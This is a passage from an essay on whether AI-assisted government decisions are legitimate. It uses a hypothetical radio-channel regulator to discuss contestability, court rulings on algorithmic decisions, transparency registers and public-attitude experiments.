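Central bank independence also depends on politicians respecting it. In August 2025 President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. He cited allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled five to four on 29 June 2026 that she could stay while her case continued, because she was entitled to notice and a chance to answer the charges. The Court did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would be sufficient cause.

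On the day the Supreme Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job for now, it also overturned a 91-year-old precedent and allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will (AP, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). The majority justified the exception for the Federal Reserve by its history, comparing it with the national banks that Congress founded in the republic's early decades. If Congress created an agency today to supervise the government's AI advisers, it would have no such historical counterpart, so a president who disliked its findings might be free to dismiss its head.

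In October, Trump set up a three-member committee, which included his own chief economic adviser, to consider Cook's removal. Her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already taken, and she refused to appear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, against Trump's wishes. Voters then gave the Democrats control of the Senate, which can reject his nominees to the board. Mint's *The midterms give Fed more room to raise rates* points out that even if he removes Cook, he can no longer count on replacing her with someone who shares his views.

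Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose as chairman of the Federal Reserve, has prompted a different worry, that the public is told too little. *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two men have spoken several times since May, and that calls Trump has revealed don't appear in the Federal Reserve's published calendars. Warsh has also shortened press conferences, and from 2028 the committee will vote on interest rates six times a year instead of eight. Kelty's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* reports that William English, a former official, warned that saying so little undercuts public understanding. An institution that voters don't understand in detail relies on habits such as publishing calendars and holding press conferences, and a new chairman can change them without asking Congress.

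AI would change this kind of struggle. A president who couldn't get the answer he wanted from an AI system might replace the person who writes its specification. If the agency had published the old specification and proof, his opponents could compare the two versions and see which line had changed. It is much harder to tell whether a committee of economists has changed its mind under pressure, since its members can always cite new data. But an AI system can't resign in protest or, like Cook, sue the president. Its instructions can be changed over a weekend, and the officials around it would need the courage to report the change.

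### Bankers can explain their models

Within a central bank, the closest parallel to an AI adviser is the computer model its staff use to forecast inflation. Most citizens couldn't read its equations, but the people who use it can. The Federal Reserve publishes its main model of the American economy, so an economist who disagrees with a forecast can run the model with different assumptions and show which one the forecast depends on.

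Central bankers still make mistakes. In 2021 most of them wrongly expected the rise in inflation to pass quickly. Afterwards they could say where they had gone wrong, for example about energy prices and shortages of workers. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to examine its forecasting. His review, published in 2024, found that the Bank's software was out of date and its main model had serious shortcomings, and recommended specific repairs.

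If a neural network predicted inflation better than these models, a central bank would have good reason to consult it. But a governor who raised interest rates because of its forecast could tell a parliamentary committee only about the network's record. The committee could judge whether it was reasonable to rely on that record and whether the bank had tested the network on earlier shocks, but it couldn't find out which assumption had led to the rate rise.

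Governors could use such a network alongside a model they understand, and explain in their minutes why they followed one or the other when the two disagreed. Hurricane forecasters already do something like this. But officials may reject the network's best forecasts because those look strangest to them. Interest rates move slowly enough for a bank to find out how often this happens, by recording the network's advice for several years and comparing its errors with the committee's.

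## Challenging decisions instead of understanding them

A parliamentary committee can question a central banker about a whole year's decisions, but the owner of the closed radio station wants to overturn just one. If she has a fair chance of succeeding, it may not matter much whether she understands why the four hundred transmitters don't fit. This suggests another account of rightful power, in which a government may bind people if they can effectively contest what it does, whether or not they understand it. Contesting a decision here means challenging it before an independent body that can change it.

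### The people as editors

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to develop the idea that democracy needs contestation as well as elections. He thinks people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Even if the regulator were fair, the station owner would still depend on its goodwill if nobody could overrule it. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits, on its merits or on whose will directs it, and concludes that the state avoids dominating its citizens only if they control it.

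Elections can't provide all of this control. Pettit argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) that elections and challenges guard against different mistakes. Parties that compete for votes have a reason to look for policies that serve everyone, so the government is less likely to overlook a good one. But a government can adopt a policy that serves only the majority, or insiders who hide what they are doing. To prevent this, people must be able to challenge a particular decision, with some chance of success, by showing that the reasons everyone accepts as relevant don't support it.

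He compares citizens to the editors of a newspaper. Editors sometimes reject or rewrite an article, but more often reporters take more care because they expect objections. Editors also share responsibility for the articles they print unchanged, because they could have stopped them. Similarly, the prospect of a successful appeal would affect how the regulator treated all four hundred stations, even if only one owner ever appealed.

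According to a handout from Colorado State University (2025), people have enough control if those who lose have reason to think it was just tough luck. They have reason to think so if decision-makers must always take account of rival claims, including theirs. The owner could probably put her loss down to bad luck if the regulator had drawn lots among the ten stations, but she couldn't if she found out that the regulator's chairman owned shares in one of the other nine.

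Pettit would not accept the proposal exactly as it stands. He thinks people can contest decisions by argument, and not just by force, only if:

- there are considerations that everyone accepts as relevant to public decisions
- it is generally clear what the government is doing and how it justifies this by those considerations
- people trust whoever hears their challenges to be impartial

The requirement of clarity can be reconciled with the words "whether or not they comprehend it", because Pettit is asking for a clear justification of the decision. The regulator can tell her that the law forbids interference, that several checkers confirmed that one station had to close, and that hers had the fewest listeners. The proposal is therefore more plausible if citizens need not understand the finding but must still be able to understand what the government claims to be doing and why.

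Pettit also thinks that people can't argue with decisions that don't fit together. Suppose a station must close if it has too few listeners or if it exceeds its power limit. The regulator asks three AI systems about another station, and follows the majority on each question:

| | Too few listeners? | Over its power limit? | Must it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | No | Yes |
| System B | No | Yes | Yes |
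| System C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each system is consistent, but the regulator ends up closing a station that, according to the regulator's own findings, has enough listeners and keeps to its limit. The regulator already agrees with the owner about both possible grounds for closing it, so she has nothing to argue against. Pettit uses a similar example to argue against government by referendum, since an electorate can't notice such contradictions and repair them. An agency can, if an official has to check that the answers are consistent with each other before she signs the order.

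### What a challenge takes

A successful challenge has several steps, and each depends on somebody knowing something.

| Step | What the regulator must provide | What somebody needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter telling the owner that it is closing her station and that an AI system produced the finding | Nothing beyond the letter |
| Grounds | The rule, the finding and the reason for choosing her station | Which facts would make the decision wrong under the rule |
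| Access to data and method | The list of interfering stations, the audience figures, the proof and the names of the checkers | Facts about the station, and how to run a program |
| An independent forum | A tribunal that the regulator doesn't control | Whether an objection, if true, would change the result |
| Power to correct | A duty to reopen the station if she wins | What else the correction would change |

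None of these steps requires anyone to know why the transmitters don't fit. The owner needs to know about her station, and the tribunal needs to know about rules and evidence. The owner may need an engineer to help with the list, but any competent engineer would do.

Governments can easily leave out notice and grounds, and the rest of the list is of little use without them. In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk describes the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. Officials use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those it identifies. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government showed the students no evidence and did not say what part the tool had played. A student can't object that she was quoting a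 newspaper if she doesn't know which post counted against her.

The forum has to be independent because few people would trust officials to judge complaints against themselves. Pettit therefore argues in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) that courts, tribunals and ombudsmen must be separate from the politicians whose laws and decrees people are challenging.

They also need a standard to apply. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) point out that contesting a decision takes more than an explanation of it. Somebody has to assess whether the decision and the explanation are permissible under the organisation's rules. The owner knows that the regulator compared audience figures, but she can contest this only if there is a rule about which criteria it may use.

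### Winning without understanding

Suppose the list shows the owner's station interfering with one on the far side of a mountain. She drives there with a receiver and hears no interference. The regulator deletes the entry, and its old proof no longer settles the matter because it was about the uncorrected list. She hasn't shown that all four hundred stations fit, but the regulator should have to ask the AI system again and keep her on the air until it has an answer.

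She could also look for a counterexample, which here means an assignment of thirty channels that works for everybody. If she spread the stations evenly, 2,470 pairs would share a channel. Someone who took ten seconds to look up each pair in the list could check her assignment in a working day. If no pair interfered, she would have won without finding the mistake in the regulator's proof. (If the proof is sound and she uses the same list, there is no such assignment to find.)

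She could also rerun the proof on checkers that their developers have since repaired. Or she could dispute the specification instead, for example by asking why the regulator counts a 20 per cent chance of poor reception as interference, or why the army needs the three channels next to the thirty.

Finally, she could bring a rival expert or AI system. Either might find that everyone would fit if one broadcaster moved a mast by two kilometres. The tribunal wouldn't have to decide which side's system was better, because a program could check the new assignment in seconds. If nobody could check either side's answer, the judges would have no good way of choosing between them.

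People can challenge some decisions without understanding the reasons for them, as the owner's challenges show. Similarly, a shopper who has paid twice for one loaf can get her money back without knowing how the till works. But someone who challenges a court's judgment usually says where the reasoning went wrong. If she can't follow it, she may be able to say only that she dislikes the result, and judges who don't understand the reasoning either will have no way to assess her complaint.

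The shopper can do this because she has another way to tell that the result is wrong. People often lack one when a system makes predictions about them. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI model to choose which of its 10,000 claimants to investigate for fraud. A claimant can clear herself by producing her payslips, but she can't show that it was wrong to suspect her, because the model estimated a risk and it may still be reasonable to investigate an honest person.

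Claimants as a group can discover more. Suppose the office investigated and cleared 300 of the 3,000 claimants in one district, and 150 of the 7,000 who live elsewhere. An honest person's chance of being investigated was about 10 per cent in that district and about 2 per cent elsewhere. This would be a serious ground for complaint, and nobody would have to look inside the model to find it. But no single claimant could know these figures unless the office published them.

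People can sometimes collect such evidence themselves. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* describes Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers had no way to tell one another which clients treated them badly. Outsiders built a tool, Turkopticon, that let them do so, and workers used it to press for better jobs.

The objection also has a moral side. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes between correcting errors and respecting people's dignity as reasons for letting them contest court decisions. Producing a counterexample is a very good way to correct errors. But if respect means addressing someone as a person who can think about reasons, a tribunal that only reruns a program falls short of it. The radio regulator can still give her reasons for the choice of station, which is where she most needs to be heard.

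The same paper asks whether explanations must match what a system did or may be plausible approximations. For a litigant challenging a decision, an approximation can be worse than no explanation, because she may spend her only hearing refuting a reason that played no part in the decision.

### What to change, or how it works

Governments could help people challenge a decision by telling them what would have to be different for it to change (the counterfactual explanation Chomanski discussed), or by opening the whole system to inspection. Pamuk asks how each approach affects who has power over whom, and finds problems with both.

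Counterfactual explanations are short, and an agency can produce them without revealing its data or its model. They tell people what they could change to get the decision they want, so people can plan. But the recipient has to take them on authority. Many different changes would usually reverse a decision, and whoever selects one for her is steering her life. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what to do to keep their child, such as being on time for appointments, stopping drinking or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Each family that complied would also make the algorithm's predictions look more accurate, which would make the algorithm harder to reform.

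Full transparency has the opposite fault, since it gives people too much to read, little of which they can use. The usual tools only approximate a complex model with a simpler one, so someone has to choose which features to preserve. Officials often can't interpret the results, so they rely on specialists, who may work for the company that sold the system. Pamuk thinks transparency gives these specialists power over both officials and citizens.

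Her example is a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county published its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, and found that staff had reduced these only because they distrusted the tool. The experts never settled their disagreement, and county officials never publicly defended their aims to the families the tool affected most.

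Pamuk instead proposes a system-level justification, in which officials explain what they set the system up to achieve, how well it does this, and who gains and loses. A good example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in England in August 2020, after ministers cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. It used teachers' rankings of their pupils and each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools suffered most. Telling one of them that she would have got an A at a different school would have been true but would not have helped her. Because the government had explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, people could see which choices had caused the unfairness. People protested, the government withdrew the grades within days, and the head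 of the exams regulator resigned.

Pupils could also compare their grades with the ones their teachers had predicted. Without that comparison, people might not have been able to tell from a government's statement of its aims that something had gone wrong.

The radio regulator can avoid some of Pamuk's objections to counterfactual explanations, because it can prove the ones it gives. If it tells the owner that there would be room for her station at half power, it can enclose the channel assignment that proves it, so she doesn't have to take the regulator's word. But the regulator would still be choosing which possibilities to mention, so it should also answer her questions. Its answers would be more useful to her than the AI system's source code. For the wider public, the most important document is the regulator's defence of using audience figures.

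### What courts and legislators have required

Courts in several countries have dealt with systems much less reliable than a proof checker. They disagree about whether people must be able to understand a decision, check it, or only challenge it.

The clearest ruling in favour of checking comes from Texas. Houston's school district used secret software from SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved her pupils' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. The teachers' union sued. Its expert testified that nobody could challenge the scores without the company's equations and code, and no one contradicted this. The district admitted that scores might contain errors, but it would not correct them promptly because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

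In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the case to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He rejected the argument that the scores were too imprecise to be a rational basis for dismissal. He also thought that SAS could keep its secrets, and that the proper remedy was for the district to stop using secret scores to dismiss teachers. The district settled in October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers because of such scores while they remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards legal fees. The ruling is less strict than the German one on voting machines, because the teachers could have relied on experts to check the scores. The radio regulator would easily meet the American standard, because it gives everyone the proof.

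A Dutch court reached a similar result in February 2020. The SyRI system combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the government had used it only in poor neighbourhoods. The government kept the risk model secret, partly so that fraudsters could not adapt to it, and did not automatically tell people when the system had flagged them. The District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges objected that it was not transparent and verifiable enough, since they could not check how the model worked and so could not tell whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate. The decision again depended on whether the system could be checked, but the judges also noted how hard it was for people to defend themselves against a report they didn't know about.

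French judges have required that algorithmic decisions be understood, though mainly by officials. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, approved a law that let agencies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. It did so because the law had safeguards, such as requiring agencies to tell people that they used an algorithm and barring them from relying on it alone when they hear appeals. The Council added that officials must control the system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. They therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without their control and approval.

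A neural network that an agency trains once and then freezes doesn't revise its own rules, so this ban may not cover it. But officials would struggle to explain in detail how it reached a particular answer. The radio regulator can't explain why its proof succeeds, but it might argue that it relied on the checkers, which follow fixed rules, and used AI only to search for the proof. The Council has not had to decide such a case.

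Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on a simpler algorithm in April 2019. The education ministry had used it to assign newly hired teachers to schools, and some were posted far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got posts they had asked for. The judges approved of automation in principle but held that an algorithm must be knowable, including who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it follows and which data it uses. Officials must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can read and understand it. The court found the procedure invalid because nobody could understand how the posts had been allocated.

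This test requires citizens to understand the rule, but not every calculation. The radio regulator would pass it, because a citizen can understand the rule against interference and the use of audience figures without reading any of the proof.

The European Union's Court of Justice has most explicitly linked understanding a decision to being able to contest it. A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In February 2025 the Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain, concisely and intelligibly, how it had used the customer's personal data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A counterfactual explanation,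 which says how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

The Court says the information is meant to let people contest automated decisions effectively, so they must be able to understand it well enough to do that. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. The case shows why such information matters. The company had given the customer information that suggested a very good credit rating, which contradicted the refusal. Anyone could notice this without knowing how the company calculated its scores.

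By the Court's standard, the regulator could not just send the owner several million lines of proof. Its covering letter, which lists ten stations and offers checked answers, would come much closer to meeting that standard.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right when certain decisions about them are based on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people for jobs, loans, welfare benefits or asylum. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the Act's preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The Act therefore requires only as much understanding as people need to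 challenge a decision.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. In practice she may have to wait, because the delay also affects the rules that define a high-risk system. The article would not help the radio station's owner either, because the Act does not list channel planning for broadcasters as a high-risk use.

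### Policies that bind everyone at once

Most of these cases concern decisions about individuals. A teacher can win back her job, but a flood wall affects a whole street, and it may already be built by the time a resident has a complaint that a court will hear. Many harms are also spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If a checked but badly specified timetable adds four minutes to 50,000 people's bus journeys, none of them is harmed enough to hire a lawyer.

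In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit accepts that appeals can't do everything and recommends also giving people a chance to object before the government decides. He warns that ministers may consult only their friends, and suggests asking a random sample of perhaps three hundred citizens who have had time to discuss the issue. The flood town could consult such a group before the council approves the specification, and residents could then object that the specification ignores the beach or counts empty houses. Objecting at that stage takes less expertise than challenging the finished plan, and nobody yet has an interest in defending the answer.

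*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* goes further and treats challenges as part of deciding what the public interest is. On this view, the nurse who wanted riverside homes to count triple was helping to define the town's aim, and didn't have to show that the council had made an error. Such arguments belong in council chambers and election campaigns more than in courts. Challenges can therefore supplement elections but not replace them.

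Organisations can also act before anyone is harmed. Privacy and civil rights groups brought the SyRI case, so the court could judge the whole scheme without waiting for a wrongly accused family to sue. Pettit (2024) includes citizens' "proxies" among those who may contest decisions. In his earlier paper, he suggested that movements for causes such as the environment or consumer rights probably matter more in this role than elected politicians.

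### Who can afford to object

The Houston teachers had a union behind them, which they needed because of the legal fees. The Austrian customer waited more than five years for the Court of Justice to rule in a case about a €10 phone contract. Few people would persist for that long. Someone whose benefits have stopped can't afford to, and she may also be the least likely to know that she can appeal.

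Appeals can fail to correct wrong decisions even when people are able to use them. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay their childcare benefits, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. Many appealed, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's harsh reading of the law, so parents who were plainly in the right lost their appeals. They had been notified of the decisions, could challenge them in court and had a complaint that anyone could understand, but the judges were unwilling to correct the injustice.

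Conclusions that people can check are cheaper to challenge, since the radio station's owner can run the same checking program as a national broadcaster. But richer challengers can still hire better engineers to examine the list and pay for more computing time to search for an alternative plan. A government that wanted a fair contest could pay for an independent engineer to help small stations.

AI may make it much easier to write an appeal, which would help people who can't afford lawyers. It could also overwhelm tribunals with appeals. A tribunal could use a program to quickly check any number of proposed channel assignments, but it couldn't deal with ten thousand well-written letters about fairness as quickly.

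### Registers that nobody can use

People can't challenge systems they don't know about, so several governments have published registers of the AI they use. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 organisations. They summed up the result as "visibility without contestability".

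About 86 per cent of the systems are intended for government employees, and the entries mostly describe technical capabilities and the time staff will save. Nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. One system at the border agency uses 28 banks of personal data to produce ranked matches and security flags, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret them. A traveller it wrongly flagged could learn from the register that the system exists, but not whether a flag requires an officer to stop her or only permits it.

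The register also doesn't name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used to process visa and study permit applications, even though it is one of the best-known and most criticised systems in the Canadian government. The government may have listed it under another name or decided that it isn't AI, but an applicant who had read about Chinook in a newspaper couldn't find it by name in the register.

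Canada also requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate study that found published assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools. Some of those tools may not have needed one, but the figure is very low for documents meant to let outsiders judge a system's risks.

Journalists and campaigners can still use the register to decide what to investigate, and they may then act on everybody else's behalf. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* draws on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where somebody can understand and use it. Canada could move towards effective transparency by adding a few lines to each entry about which decisions the system affects, what rule it serves, how often officials depart from its output,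 how often people have appealed successfully, and where to send an objection.

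## What people accept when they are asked

People may reject a decision even if the government publishes its proof and hears every appeal fairly, and hardly anyone may mind if it does neither. Researchers try to learn which is more likely by describing imaginary decisions to people and asking what they think. The answers measure perceived legitimacy, which is different from the right to decide, but they are useful to a regulator that needs four hundred broadcasters to follow its plan.

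### Accuracy or an explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for each of twenty uses of AI to be explainable, even if the system performed accurately. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings were about the same whether the system made the decision or only advised a person. In another study, 84 Americans thought explanations mattered more when the stakes were high and when a resource was scarce, such as vaccines in the flu season. Radio channels are scarce and losing one can end a business, so people would presumably want an explanation of the regulator's finding.

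The researchers then had people use a slider to choose between a completely accurate system that was not at all explainable and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. A sample of 1,344 Americans, representative by age, race and gender, leaned towards accuracy. They leaned slightly further that way when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, so the conditions that made people want an explanation also made them more willing to give it up. But the answers varied widely, and the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) from the middle of the slider, so many people must have preferred the explainable system. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive.

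Germans seem to make a similar choice. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* describes two conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a proposal at once to estimate how much each one matters. More than 3,000 people from representative samples took part. For algorithms in policing and healthcare, they were willing to give up transparency and a say for the people affected in return for small gains in effectiveness.

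People who discussed the question for longer gave a more mixed answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each of 18 people who met for five days. In healthcare, the juries favoured accuracy. In the other scenarios, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations help individuals and society to learn and do better. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but they had more time to think than people who answered by moving a slider.

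In the slider studies, participants had to take the system's accuracy as given. Citizens have to find out how accurate a system is, or trust whoever tells them. So these results support the idea that people would accept a conclusion without an explanation once they believed it was right. They don't show whether a published proof would convince people that a conclusion is right.

### Who makes the decision

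In April 2019 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a German online panel about the European Union's annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. One group read that politicians had decided on the budget, another that an AI system had decided alone, and a third that politicians had passed a budget that an AI system had suggested. Respondents then rated several statements from 1 to 5. The table compares the average ratings of the two AI groups with those of the group that read about politicians alone.

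| | AI system alone | AI system suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens could take part | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| The process was fair and appropriate | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| The budget would achieve its goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| I accept the decision | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

Starke and Lünich's respondents thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals when an AI system had set it alone. They seem to judge results partly by who produced them, so a regulator can't assume that a better channel plan will win more approval. Even politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 for letting citizens take part. The respondents were volunteers and better educated than the German public, and the two procedures that involved AI were hypothetical.

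In 2025, researchers in Finland reported a larger experiment on algorithms in child protection, with 842 senior officials and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Being open about the algorithm and leaving discretion to human staff both increased perceived legitimacy, but the effects were larger among the officials. Officials who design such safeguards may therefore overestimate how much the safeguards reassure citizens.

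### Losing control

People can approve of a system and still feel that it takes something from them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in Britain to read about tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessments for bail. For each service, respondents read one of five randomly assigned versions. One described human officials, who were slow and sometimes made mistakes. Another described an AI system that did the work faster and more cheaply. The other three repeated the AI description and added a paragraph about one danger: that the state could no longer manage without the system, that people could hardly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could assess how it worked.

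Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also strengthened people's feeling that they were losing control, from 4.14 for human officials to about 4.5 for the AI system on a scale from 1 to 7. When the description included any of the dangers, this feeling reached about 5.4 and trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a danger wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues think governments may therefore suffer "failure by success", in which AI wins support by working well but loses it as people learn more about it. The forecast is plausible, but they did not follow anyone over time.

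The paragraph about assessment combined several complaints. In the tax version, the manufacturer kept its data and rules secret, critics suspected the system of favouring wealthy taxpayers, nobody could verify it independently, and the system gave no reasons. A reader could have objected to any of these. Only the lack of reasons applies to the radio finding, which anyone can verify. No version described a secretive human official for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in trust was due to AI and how much to bad government.

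### Reasons instead of source code

If people mainly miss reasons, a government could give them reasons without disclosing the rest. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht argued for something like this in 2020. They distinguished openness about process, which means publishing meetings, source code and training data, from openness about rationale, which means telling people what the decision is, why it was made and who is responsible. They thought openness about rationale would usually increase perceived legitimacy more.

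They illustrate this with a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*, in which an official types a claimant's details into her computer and says, "Computer says no". Showing the claimant the algorithm would be no more helpful. In their own example, a customer learns from a bank's system that a loan of this size requires a certain amount of collateral, because too many people with less have defaulted. She then knows what she would need to get the loan, and can appeal to the clerk if she thinks the rule is unfair.

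De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht doubt the usual arguments for publishing everything. Officials setting a system's goals need to ask questions that sound stupid and to change their minds, which is hard to do in front of an audience. The public may not find the important parts in a mass of code. People who can't understand the code may feel less in control than before, or suspect that officials are using a different version. Watching real decisions being made can also disappoint people, because the process is messier than they imagine. Earlier experiments had found that openness in government doesn't reliably increase trust and sometimes reduces it.

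They think a short list of reasons lets citizens respond to alarms, as a fire brigade does, without having to patrol all the time. Giving people reasons also shows them respect, which may help them accept a defeat. They would still give auditors and researchers access to the algorithms, and admit that their analysis rests on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses".

Their objections to publishing code mostly don't apply to publishing a proof. Several million lines would overwhelm a reader, but the station's owner only has to run the file through a checker, which doesn't have to be the regulator's. The regulator's letter explains why it chose her station and encloses the program, so it would come close to what they recommend.

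### Reasons that are persuasive and false

If giving reasons makes people more likely to accept a decision, giving false reasons might do so too. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht considered the danger that officials would invent respectable arguments after making a decision. They replied that powerful people may not behave very differently in private, citing research on European Union lobbyists, who have to present serious arguments even behind closed doors. However, those arguments may not be the lobbyists' real reasons.

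In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to go first at a university photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60 per cent of those asked agreed without hearing a reason, 94 per cent agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when told only that the person had to make copies, which explained nothing. When the request was for twenty pages, the empty reason didn't help, but the real one still did. People may examine a reason more closely when they have more to lose by accepting it, so the owner of a closed station would probably look carefully at the reason she was given, while her listeners might not.

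Officials have also falsely blamed complexity for their decisions. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. Officials blamed a very complex algorithm, but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Anyone who believed the excuse would have thought that nobody could have done better.

Governments may soon have subtler ways to increase acceptance. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences with a policy issue. A visualisation then shows these experiences alongside predictions of how many people support the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the visualisation increased perceived legitimacy and trust, although every participant saw decisions that went against their preferences. Such a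 system could help people understand why their neighbours disagree with them. A government could also use it to make a bad decision easier to accept, especially if nobody checked the predictions.

### An experiment that separates a check from an explanation

Some recent experiments vary safeguards separately. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, by Haim and Yogev, reports a conjoint experiment on government algorithms in which 1,213 American adults each evaluated five policy proposals. Accuracy, explanations and oversight were separate features, and Haim and Yogev expected all three to make a proposal more acceptable. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a similar design for job applications. It varies whether applicants get an explanation, whether a person will review a rejection, whether an independent body has audited the system for bias,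 and how often the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants. Stating the error rate makes it possible to test whether people value the safeguards for anything besides preventing mistakes.

But an audit or an oversight body reports on a system in general, and citizens have to trust the report. The radio proof confirms a single conclusion, and citizens can test it themselves. An experiment on this difference could randomly give people one of four letters closing a station:

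| | The letter says why the stations don't fit | The letter doesn't say why |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can confirm the finding** | Letter A | Letter B |
| **Nobody outside the regulator can confirm it** | Letter C | Letter D |

Letter B describes the regulator's real position, while the paragraph that Wuttke and colleagues used was closest to letter D. Comparing B with D would show how much a check matters to people who get no explanation. Comparing A with B would show how much an explanation adds once people have a check. The most interesting comparison is between B and C, because C is more legitimate under many theories of legitimacy, even though its explanation could be false. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two letters would require about 250 people for each letter, or 1,000 in total.

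Every letter should also report the same record of accuracy, since people may otherwise take the lack of a check as a sign that the finding is wrong. Another set of letters should attribute the finding to a human engineer, to show whether people hold AI to a stricter standard. Some participants should run the checking program themselves, because reading that a check exists may feel different from doing one. Finally, the researchers could tell some people who received letter C that the explanation was false and ask them again, because a government that relies on acceptance needs to know whether that acceptance would last if people learned the truth.

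### From a questionnaire to a real decision

Even a perfect version of this experiment would record only what people say about a station that isn't theirs. Participants in the British study received 90 pence for a few minutes' work, and none of them lost a benefit or a tax refund because of what they read. People's opinions also don't always match their behaviour. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 study in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but didn't make people more willing to use the system again.

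Approval wouldn't show that the regulator had a right to close the station, just as disapproval based on a false rumour about the checkers wouldn't show that it lacked that right. Low acceptance is still worth investigating, since people sometimes distrust a decision because something is wrong with it. Residents who reject a flood plan, for example, may know that the survey missed a street.

Low acceptance is still worth investigating, since people sometimes distrust a decision because something is wrong with it. Residents who reject a flood plan may know that the survey missed a street.

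Low acceptance also makes a decision harder to carry out. A channel plan works only if the other 399 stations keep to their assigned channels, and no regulator has enough inspectors to watch them all. Broadcasters who think the finding is a sham have less reason to obey when nobody is monitoring them. In the tax experiment that Engel described, which used real money, people paid more honestly under systems that gave them more influence.

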